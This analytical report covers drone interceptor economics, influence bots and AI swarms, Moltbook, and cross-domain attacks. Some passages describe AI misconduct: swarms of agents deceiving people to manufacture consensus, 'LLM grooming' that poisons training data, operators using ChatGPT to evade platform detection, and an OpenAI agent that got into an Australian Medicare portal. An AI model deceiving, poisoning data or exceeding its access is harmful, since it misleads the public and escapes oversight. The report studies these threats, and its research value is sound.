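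In TASS's *Yolka drone effective against new AI-equipped Ukrainian drones*, a Russian unit claimed that a Yolka took 20 seconds to hit a Ukrainian drone that a machine gunner had missed. At top speed, the Yolka would have flown at most 1.3 km in that time. TASS is a Russian state agency, and the account comes from the unit itself. Euronews' *Проверка фактов* (2026), a fact-check, provides some outside evidence that the weapon works. It identified a Yolka in a widely shared video of an interception, but one video doesn't show how often the weapon misses.

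The unit also told TASS that Ukrainian drones had begun turning away when fired on, and concluded that AI was probably flying them. But the soldiers said these drones could be controlled at long range, which fits a remote pilot with a good radio link at least as well as AI.

Russia is adding other models. The Kokoshnik weighs 1.2 kg, reaches 280 km/h and can follow a target by itself. Its maker hoped that mobile air-defence teams would start using it by the end of the year, according to TASS's *Russian mobile air defense teams to begin using Kokoshnik interceptor against UAVs* (2026). *Борьба за малое небо* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state broadcaster RT, names two more, the Molniya-PVO and the Sokol-I.

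Larger drones have begun to do similar work with missiles. According to Airbus, its Bird of Prey drone searched for a medium-sized attack drone, detected and classified it autonomously, and engaged it with a small air-to-air missile in a first demonstration flight in early 2026. Airbus's description leaves open whether a person approved the shot. The demonstration provides no evidence about how the aircraft would cope with a target that jams, blinds or shoots at it.

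### How often do interceptors hit?

Ukrainian officials have reported very different success rates for interceptor drones. The National Security and Defense Council reported a "mission success rate" above 60% in January 2026, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Interceptor Drones Now Account for 30% of Air Defense Kills* (2026) quotes an average of 68% from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy. But according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, interceptors made about 6,300 flights in February and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, which is about one kill for every four flights, or 24%.

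The two figures probably count different things. If pilots find the target on about 37% of flights and officials count only those flights, a 65% success rate works out to about one kill in four flights. Crews may also send several interceptors at one target. If they send 2.7 on average and bring down 65% of the targets, about 24% of flights end in a kill. February's weather can't have helped either, because pilots have to see a target to ram it and cloud blocks their view.

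The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how many interceptors to buy, because every flight uses a drone. It is somewhat pessimistic, since a pilot who finds no target can sometimes recover and reuse the interceptor.

Production figures also overstate how much fighting these drones do. The defence ministry said units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, or about 45,000 a month, which is seven times the number of flights in February. Some would have gone into reserve or training, and the flight count may not cover every unit. However, Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the air force's interceptor drones, said in February that production was not a problem and that the main difficulty was finding crews. Flights rose by nearly 55% in March, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026).

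*Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that, according to Cherevashenko, interceptors account for 30% of all aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine. Syrskyi put their share of Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv in February at more than 70%. The figures do not conflict, because Syrskyi's covers only one type of target over the capital. Both are shares of targets destroyed, which are easy to confuse with success rates. Butterworth-Hayes gives interceptors a "success rate" of 68% to 70% alongside percentages for jamming and machine guns that are shares of targets destroyed.

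Decoys make air defence look better than it is. Russia sends light foam-and-plywood drones, the Gerbera and the Parodiya, to use up interceptors and confuse radar operators. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that 17% of all the drones Russia launched in December 2025 hit something, compared with 28% of those that carried a warhead.

UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have shot down* (2026) reports 408,000 Russian drones destroyed in just under ten months, including over 35,000 Shaheds, all recorded on video in the army's DELTA system and checked by Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme. Video helps to check claimed kills, but the government checking them is also asking allies for money and weapons, and a success rate also requires an honest count of the misses.

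### What does a kill cost?

The average cost of a kill is the price of the interceptor divided by the probability that it destroys its target. A $4,000 interceptor with a 65% chance of success costs about $6,200 per kill. At February's rate of 4.2 flights per kill, the cost is about $16,800.

Estimates of a Shahed's cost vary widely. Air Force Times gives as little as $35,000, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, while VietNamNet's *Iran công khai chi phí sản xuất UAV Shahed* quotes a CSIS range of $20,000 to $50,000. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania desarrolla interceptores de 20.000 euros* (2026) puts Russia's Geran-2 at about $70,000, and UNITED24 Media says a Shahed can cost more than $100,000. A missile for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million.

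| Weapon | Cost per kill | Compared with a $35,000 Shahed | Compared with a $100,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, 65% success | $6,200 | 18% | 6% |
| Interceptor, 24% success | $16,800 | 48% | 17% |
| Patriot missile, if it never misses | Over $3 million | About 86 times | About 30 times |

Even with the lowest estimate of the Shahed's price, $20,000, and the lower success rate, the interceptors needed for each kill cost slightly less than the Shahed. At $4,000 each, interceptors would have to miss almost nine times out of ten before a kill cost more than a $35,000 Shahed.

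The price of the interceptor is only part of the cost of destroying a target. Delo.ua's *Дешевый дрон не означает дешевое сбитие* gives a hypothetical example in which a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 targets and spends another $400,000 on radar, crews and maintenance. Each kill then costs $24,000, or 2.4 times the price of an interceptor. The article adds that an expensive missile may be better value than a cheap drone if the missile hits on the first attempt and the drone needs three.

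Decoys raise the cost further. If a third of the drones shot down are decoys, roughly their share of Russia's mass attacks, the cost of downing each real attack drone rises by half, to about $9,200 at the higher success rate and $25,200 at the lower one. Russia pays for the decoys too, but they are much simpler to make.

A favourable cost ratio may still be hard to sustain. Air Force Times puts Russia's economy at nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's. If Ukraine spends 48 cents for every dollar Russia spends on Shaheds, the burden relative to its economy is almost five times as heavy, unless allies pay part of it. The damage a Shahed would do, rather than its price, is the right measure for a commander deciding whether to fire at one heading for a power station, and that damage could easily justify a missile that costs far more than the drone. Cost per kill is a better guide to how long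 a country can keep defending itself than to whether a particular shot is worthwhile.

### Faster attackers

By May 2026 Ukraine was winning this contest. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones that month, and interception rates peaked at around 95%, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July.

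The newer models, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, fly at 500 to 600 km/h in most accounts, though Moskalenko puts their speed above 800 km/h. A Sting cannot catch them from behind. If it meets one head-on, the two approach each other at about 800 km/h or more, so a program that recognises its target a kilometre away has around 4.5 seconds to steer into it. It has about 31 seconds when chasing an ordinary Shahed from behind. Machine-gun crews' time to react has also fallen, from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026).

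Moskalenko thinks interceptors need to reach at least 450 km/h to catch the jets when these turn or slow down to save fuel. Official figures suggest that Ukraine's defences as a whole have improved since September.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Jets downed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Over 2,730 | Over 1,500 | 55% |
| October | About 4,000 | 2,688 | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77% |

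Zelenskyy gave the September figures, reported in UNN's *Zelenskyy stated that the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at* (2026). The October rate comes from the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026), and the number downed comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). Dividing the number downed by the rate gives the number launched. The November figures come from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

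The improvement is probably real, but a week is a short period and rates vary widely. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) notes that the air force reported its record rate against jet-powered Shahed drones on 30 September, at the end of a month that averaged 55%. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which put the rate at 77% before the satellite restrictions of 14 to 24 October and about 74% during them. Those figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 66% for the whole of October, unless the two counts use different methods or the defence almost collapsed in the last week.

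A higher rate also doesn't mean that few drones get through. In October, Ukraine failed to destroy 1,614 of the 6,473 Shaheds of all types Russia launched. At a rate of 95%, about 375 of May's larger total would have got through. Some of these drones crash or miss, so not all did damage. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet drones but only about 70 others got past the defences in the November week.

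The General Staff's totals cover every weapon, from jammers to missiles, so interceptor drones account for only part of them. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that F-16s and other fighter aircraft play a significant part against the jet-powered drones. The 30% share for interceptor drones dates from February, before Russia launched jet-powered drones in large numbers.

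Ukraine is producing new interceptor drones, but not many. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine aims to produce up to 400 interceptor drones* reports that an engine shortage was slowing the work and that only one of five models under test would reach production of around 400 by the end of October. UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones* reports that Andriy Hrytsenyuk, the head of Brave1, later said seven types were in use against jet-powered Shahed drones, 22 teams were working on fast interceptors, and well over a thousand had been ordered.

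The new weapons cost more. Two that Brave1 is backing should cost $20,000 to $25,000 per launch, or $31,000 to $38,000 per kill at 65% success and $84,000 to $105,000 at 24%. If a jet costs about as much as the $70,000 estimate for a Geran-2, the interceptors have to succeed 29% to 36% of the time to break even, which is above February's rate for the much cheaper drones. The Ukrainian company F-Drones hopes to sell a jet-powered interceptor, the F-Jet 80, for about $7,000, which would lower the break-even rate to 10%. Until such weapons are plentiful, the cost of shooting down a jet depends on which weapons are available. One charity estimates that it ranges from $2,000 to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*).

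*A war of drones* blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to foresee the jets. Hrytsenyuk says that Brave1 began to fund teams working on them in the summer of 2025. Both can be right, because the state gave six companies about $22 million in 2025 for interceptors and their components, which can pay for prototypes but not for thousands of engines and trained crews. Hrytsenyuk recalls that it took half a year to scale up production of the earlier interceptors. An attacker who changes the design of its drones can therefore expect an advantage for several months before the defence catches up.

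### Too many at once

Even a good defence fails if enough attackers arrive together. Suppose *m* interceptors face *n* attack drones, and each interceptor has one attempt, which destroys its target with probability *p*. If there are at least as many attackers as interceptors, the average number that get through is *n* − *mp*. If there are enough interceptors for *k* attempts at each attacker, the average is *n*(1 − *p*)^*k*. The table uses *m* = 100 and *p* = 0.65.

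| Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 6 (12%) |
| 100 | 1 | 35 (35%) |
| 200 | 1 for every two attackers | 135 (68%) |
| 400 | 1 for every four attackers | 335 (84%) |

Doubling the attack from 50 to 100 drones lets almost six times as many through. Once the attackers outnumber the interceptors, every additional one gets past. Thomas Withington, an air-defence specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, gives a simpler rule of thumb in La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* that about 10% get through. By that rule, if Russia shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night, as it claimed, about 150 others would have got through, though nobody has verified Russia's count. The rule is reasonable until the defence runs out of interceptors.

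Decoys use up interceptors sooner. If 100 real attackers and 100 decoys face 100 interceptors and the defender can't tell them apart, half the interceptors chase decoys, and about 68 real attackers get through, compared with 35 without decoys.

The attacker also chooses where to concentrate. Suppose Ukraine had 1,000 interceptors, 100 in each of ten cities, and Russia sent 400 drones. If Russia divided them equally, each city would have enough interceptors for two or three attempts at each drone, and about 33 drones would get through in total. If Russia sent all 400 to one city, 335 would get through. The interceptors in the other nine cities would go unused unless their crews could move in time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's thinly defended border has the same weakness.

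These calculations assume that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. In fog, all the pilots lose sight of their targets together, so a second attempt does little to improve the odds of a hit. An attacker can exploit this by waiting for bad weather.

The value of *m* depends on how many interceptions the crews can carry out while the attackers are within reach, which may be far fewer than the interceptors in store. A Shahed takes about 16 minutes to fly straight across the middle of a circle with a radius of 25 km. A pilot who needs eight minutes to launch, chase and ram can attack two drones in that time. If software does the flying and the operator needs only a minute per target, the same person can attack 16. For an air force that is short of crews, this may be a stronger reason to automate than jamming is. But the operator then has only a minute per target to notice that the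 software has chosen a decoy or one of Ukraine's own aircraft.

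## What do competing bots do to public debate?

An influence bot is an automated account that poses as an ordinary person to sway public opinion. The people who run these accounts keep changing them to escape detection software. A social media company that hunts for bots will sometimes suspend a real person, just as a drone operator who has one minute to tell a Shahed attack drone from a decoy will sometimes pick the wrong target. Public debate can suffer both from the bots that escape detection and from mistakes about who is a bot.

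### How detection works

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a research review, distinguishes three levels of detection: an account's profile and history, the content of its posts, and coordination among many accounts. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, most methods for finding coordination rely on surface overlap, meaning that accounts share identical links, repeat the same hashtags, copy each other's text or post at almost the same moment.

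The software estimates how unlikely the overlap would be if the accounts were independent. Suppose one account has shared five articles, and an unconnected user has a 1% chance of sharing each of them. The chance that this user shares all five is one in ten billion. But if both users belong to a supporters' group whose members share half of what the organisers post, the chance is one in 32. A large group of genuine campaigners will contain many pairs of accounts that look coordinated, because the campaigners do coordinate what they share.

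Investigators therefore combine several signals. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company Cyabra examined accounts that discussed six races. It checked when the accounts were created, whether many posted at the same time, and whether they repeated identical talking points, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). One account in Kansas, created in April or later, had posted nearly 11,000 messages.

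Language models make bot networks harder to detect from their text. An operator used to paste one message into hundreds of accounts, which made the network easy to find. A model can now write hundreds of different versions for almost nothing. Programs that detect machine-written text judge one message at a time, and *TeleTwin* describes their reliability on short posts in several languages as limited. It also cites an experiment in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network of language-model bots.

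An account's history is harder to fake than its posts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports that a detector using only account history did about as well as one that also used the text. The history-only detector kept its accuracy when the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human writing. The result is encouraging, but an operator who hijacks a real person's account also gets that account's real history.

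Operators adapt to the other signals too. In June 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that the operators planned to build believable personas that posted about daily life, and to run the accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. OpenAI found little or no authentic engagement with the campaign. This may be partly because bots gain visibility by boosting each other's posts, so operators who coordinate less to avoid detection also lose reach.

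### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many people if bots are rare. Suppose a detector classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people correctly, and a platform runs it on 10,000 accounts. If 5% of the accounts are bots, there are 500 bots and 9,500 people. The detector flags 475 of the bots and 5% of the people, which is also 475, so half of the accounts it flags belong to real people.

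| Share of bots | Bots caught | People wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

The same arithmetic applies to published counts of fake accounts. Cyabra classified about 19,300 of 168,000 accounts (11.5%) as fake or coordinated. If its method correctly classified 95% of such accounts and 95% of genuine ones, the true share would be about 7%, and roughly 7,800 of the flagged accounts (40%) would belong to genuine users. The method may be much more accurate than that, but a count of suspected bots is hard to interpret without an error rate.

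Detectors also make more mistakes with some users than with others. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that standard tests overstate detectors' accuracy because they compare bots with randomly chosen people, most of whom rarely post. Real people who post as often as bots do are harder to classify. If a tenth of real users post that often, and a detector wrongly flags 32% of them but only 2% of other real users, its average error rate on real people is 5%, even though it flags almost a third of the most active ones.

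Requiring two independent signals to agree would help a great deal. If each is 95% accurate, the platform in the example still catches about 451 of its 500 bots and wrongly flags only about 24 people. In practice, though, the errors are partly correlated, because a devoted campaigner who posts constantly and repeats the party's slogans may trigger both signals. Detectors also get worse as bots change, and the review recommends training them on one election and testing them on a later one.

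### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha et al., 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) argues that language models allow a new kind of influence campaign. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, and coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older botnets followed rigid scripts, so they repeated themselves and did not respond to what was happening around them.

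According to Schroeder and colleagues, the main danger is manufactured consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by how many others seem to believe it, which is sensible if those others made up their minds independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person who endorses it is right 60% of the time. One endorsement raises the odds that it is true to 1.5 to 1, and ten independent endorsements raise them to about 58 to 1 (1.5^10). If one operator wrote all ten and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they are no evidence for it, but a reader who thinks ten strangers wrote them will be almost certain it is true.

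A swarm could give each community its own version of a story, or make harassment of a journalist look spontaneous. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Defenders could in principle answer with swarms of their own. Schroeder and colleagues doubt the contest would be even, because platforms often reward outrage and because honest campaigners cannot use deception or impersonation. Defensive bots that posted indiscriminately would also crowd out the human voices they were meant to protect.

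Swarms might also contaminate the text from which later AI models learn, a tactic called LLM grooming. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects training data. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the articles have changed any model's answers.

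False stories can also reach chatbots by a faster route. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. Independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim by the next morning.

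A day is too short to retrain a model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the story through web search. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the analysis and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes the error to a data void. This is a period when a claim is circulating and no reliable source has yet addressed it. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

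### How persuasive is AI?

The swarm argument depends on AI being able to change minds, and there is now good evidence that it can, at least in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

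The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and were paid to research them. The table gives the average shift in agreement compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
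| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It lost its advantage only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, which made it as persuasive as the coached debaters.

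Volume therefore seems to explain most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims changed minds more. This is a correlation across 13 group averages, so it is weaker evidence than the speed experiment. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

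In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

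The participants were also paid to have a long conversation, which few people would have with a stranger online. Influence bots mostly write short posts and replies, so they cannot use the AI's main advantage, which is how much it can say. They are still cheap, and an operator who can produce thousands of passable debaters does not need them to beat the world champion.

### Operations that investigators have caught

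In the operations uncovered so far, people directed the campaigns and used AI for parts of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's website. Of the 36 website articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were stolen from elsewhere, some with false authors. Typical posts drew few views, though the related Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign near the bottom of the third category on a six-level impact scale.

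The most successful operation relied heavily on people. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that a Russian campaign had set up a research centre in Latin America. Its local staff interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the campaign at level five, its first case to reach that level, because it had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. An Iranian operation in the same report used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets.

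In an earlier case, an operator linked to the pro-Kremlin Rybar network generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X published them. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that the most popular post got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. The largest account had over 600,000 followers and the smallest had 827. This is close to a controlled comparison because the same model wrote all the posts, so audience size probably explains most of the difference in views.

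Operators' claims of success are a poor guide to their campaigns' effect. The people behind the Latin American centre asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* says internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' results. The Iranian operation and the Chinese Facebook campaign each looked like the work of a hired firm, and contractors have a reason to impress their clients.

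None of these campaigns fits the definition of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, distinguishes swarms from automated botnets and from campaigns that people run with AI tools, and most known cases are of the last kind. Swarms may still exist, because OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and a competent operator could run a swarm on freely available ones.

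### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Within three days over 150,000 agents had registered, most of them running on OpenClaw, the program behind the misbehaving assistants in *Agents of Chaos*. Screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete were reported around the world.

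Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this came from people. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post breaks that rhythm. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a ratio of about 0.1, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 11 hours, which have the same average, give a ratio above 1.

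Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence. None of the six most famous episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of each other, wrote 32% of all comments, about 143,000.

Li's percentages are less certain than the general conclusion. Only 18% of the agents that posted or commented had enough posts to classify, and an agent may post irregularly for reasons unrelated to its owner. Li expected promotional content and the characteristics of the owners' accounts to correlate with irregular timing, but neither did. The main support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. Irregular agents made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterward, compared with 36.9% overall.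 This shows that their owners were paying attention, but not necessarily that they dictated the posts.

Other evidence also suggests that people shaped what appeared on Moltbook. The security company Wiz found that accounts belonging to about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, an average of 88 each. An exposed database let anyone post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that even agents acting on their own follow files in which their owners specify the agents' beliefs, personality and posting habits. It also found that people got past the check meant to keep humans out and used the site for spam.

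*Form Without Function* (2026) found that the agents that did act alone rarely argued, that their votes carried little information, and that changes to the site's instructions altered their behaviour overnight. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents spontaneously form political movements. However, nobody had given these agents a shared goal, as the operator of a swarm would. Moltbook's clearest political effect was on its human audience, much of which mistook people posing as machines for machines expressing their own opinions.

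### The case for doubt

Sceptics have strong evidence that most influence operations reach few people. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Cyabra estimated that suspect accounts wrote about one in nine posts on the 2026 races, but that posts by real users received 99.8% of all views on X. If suspect accounts also wrote about one in nine of the posts on X, their posts averaged about a sixtieth as many views as genuine ones.

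CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to influence voters in the midterms, but that the attempts seemed minimal. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts on X, boosted by over 1,000 bots, with no known effect on any election result. Talarico won his race despite the fake video, but one can't tell from his victory how many votes he lost because of it.

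Schroeder and colleagues reply that human operators in 2016 were slow and expensive, and that AI removes those limits. The midterms weaken this reply, because AI was widely available by then and the foreign campaigns still struggled to find an audience. Producing text cheaply doesn't ensure that people read it. The Latin American and Talarico cases suggest that operations become dangerous when they reach the existing audiences of politicians, established media or chatbots.

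Fear of bots can do harm even when the bots fail. Some operators may welcome exposure, because news of a plot spreads as much confusion as the plot itself. People can discredit an opponent by calling them a bot, and mistakes by bot detectors support such accusations. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that fakes also allow people to dismiss real evidence as invented. He considers the gradual loss of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes, and one that election results cannot measure.

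### What would settle the question

Small effects are very hard to detect, yet sceptics rely heavily on the absence of detectable effects. Suppose 1% of voters have a conversation like those in Hackenburg's experiments and move by 12.9 points. The average shift across all voters is then 0.13 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a randomised trial would need about 850,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. A trial that compared only people who had the conversation with similar people who had not would need about 85 in each group. Laboratory experiments can therefore find large effects that would be undetectable in an election, and an ordinary opinion poll could not distinguish a 0.13-point shift from no shift.

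Only the platforms could run a trial at the larger scale. When a company discovers an influence network, it could hide the network's posts from a random half of users while it investigates, then compare the two halves' opinions and turnout. The comparison would have to include people who hear the claims second-hand, from a politician or a chatbot, because that seems to be how the claims have most of their effect. Leaving the other half exposed to known manipulation is ethically awkward, but platforms already leave all users exposed while they investigate.

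The swarm argument would gain much more support if investigators found a network whose agents changed tactics without human instructions and built a following among real users. Logs showing which model wrote each post and when a person intervened could establish whether the agents changed tactics on their own. Researchers would also have to test detectors on the most active genuine users and publish the error rates. Otherwise, a platform that reports more bots may only be mislabeling more real people.

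## How does an attack in one domain do harm in the other two?

An attack in any of the three domains can do harm in either of the other two, which makes six directions. The table gives one documented case for each.

| Direction | Case | How the harm crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Digital to physical | Attacks on Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 and December 2016 | Intruders, and a year later malware, opened circuit breakers and cut the power |
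| Digital to political | An OpenAI agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal, 2026 | One company's agent became the business of a parliamentary hearing |
| Physical to digital | Russian strikes on Ukraine's power grid, from October 2022 | Phone masts and routers lost electricity |
| Physical to political | Drone sightings at European airports, autumn 2025 | Airports closed, and politicians suspected Russia without publishing proof |
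| Political to digital | The Starlink whitelist in Ukraine, February 2026 | Under a government rule, a satellite network cut off unregistered terminals |
| Political to physical | Riots after the Southport murders in England, summer 2024 | A false rumour about the killer helped to draw crowds that attacked mosques and asylum seekers' hotels |

### Power cuts, airports and rumours

On 23 December 2015, intruders who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies took control of the operators' computers and opened the breakers at about 30 substations. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. A year later, a program that researchers named Industroyer opened breakers at a substation near Kyiv, causing an outage of about an hour. The program could send commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses, so nobody had to control the operators' computers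 by hand.

Both times, engineers restored power largely by switching the equipment back on by hand. The security company Dragos argued in 2019 that Industroyer's makers had counted on this to cause physical damage. The malware was also designed to disable the relays that protect equipment from overloads, so engineers in a hurry might have reconnected the substation without protection and wrecked it. A mistake in the code kept that feature from working.

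Russia's missiles and Shahed drones have since done far more harm to the grid than its hackers did. A phone mast typically has batteries for a few hours, so longer power cuts also cut off phone and internet users. Ukrainians responded partly by buying terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which need only a generator and a clear view of the sky. The strikes on the grid therefore made Ukraine more dependent on a network that an American company controls.

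The airport closures did little physical harm. Copenhagen's airport closed for almost four hours on the night of 22 September 2025 after reports of large drones, and Oslo's closed the same night. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, called the Copenhagen incident the most serious attack so far on the country's critical infrastructure and did not rule out Russian involvement, which Moscow denied. Munich's airport closed twice in early October. Journalists who re-examined that autumn's sightings across Europe found that many lacked physical evidence and that some of the reported drones were ordinary aircraft.

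Airports have good reason to close on weak evidence of a drone. Suppose closing costs 1 million euros, a collision with an airliner would cost 1 billion, and a real drone near the runway has a one in ten chance of causing one. Closing is then worthwhile unless more than 99 in 100 reports are false. But the public hears about the closures without the reasoning, so ten closures look like ten attacks. A hostile state could exploit this by flying a few real drones, or benefit from mistaken reports without flying any.

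In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the matter reached a parliamentary hearing in October 2026. The political harm would be a loss of trust, for example if patients started to withhold information from a health system they thought was insecure. The hearing itself is not a harm, since holding companies to account is part of a parliament's job. Unlike the Hugging Face breach, this case involved an American company's agent getting into a foreign government's service.

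After a man murdered three girls in Southport on 29 July 2024, a false claim that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, along with an invented name. Recommendation software on X and TikTok suggested that name to users who had not looked for it. Rioters attacked the town's mosque on the evening of 30 July. The rumour does not fully explain the rioting, because some of the worst came in the days after 1 August, when a judge allowed the press to name the real suspect, who was born in Cardiff.

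### The Starlink whitelist, link by link

Khimich's *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (2026) reports that Russian soldiers were using smuggled Starlink terminals by the end of 2023. In December 2025, they began using them to guide attack drones on a large scale. A basic Shahed flies to preset coordinates and cannot follow a truck, but a satellite link lets a distant pilot watch the drone's video and steer it. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the Russian unit Rubikon used such drones, which flew low and resisted jamming, to hit moving vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in western Donbas.

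On 26 January 2026, a drone controlled over Starlink circled above Kyiv for several hours. The next day, another reportedly hit a passenger train in Kharkiv region and killed six people, only one of them a serviceman, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry had contacted SpaceX within hours of the first reports of such drones over its cities, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine is Securing Starlink Access*.

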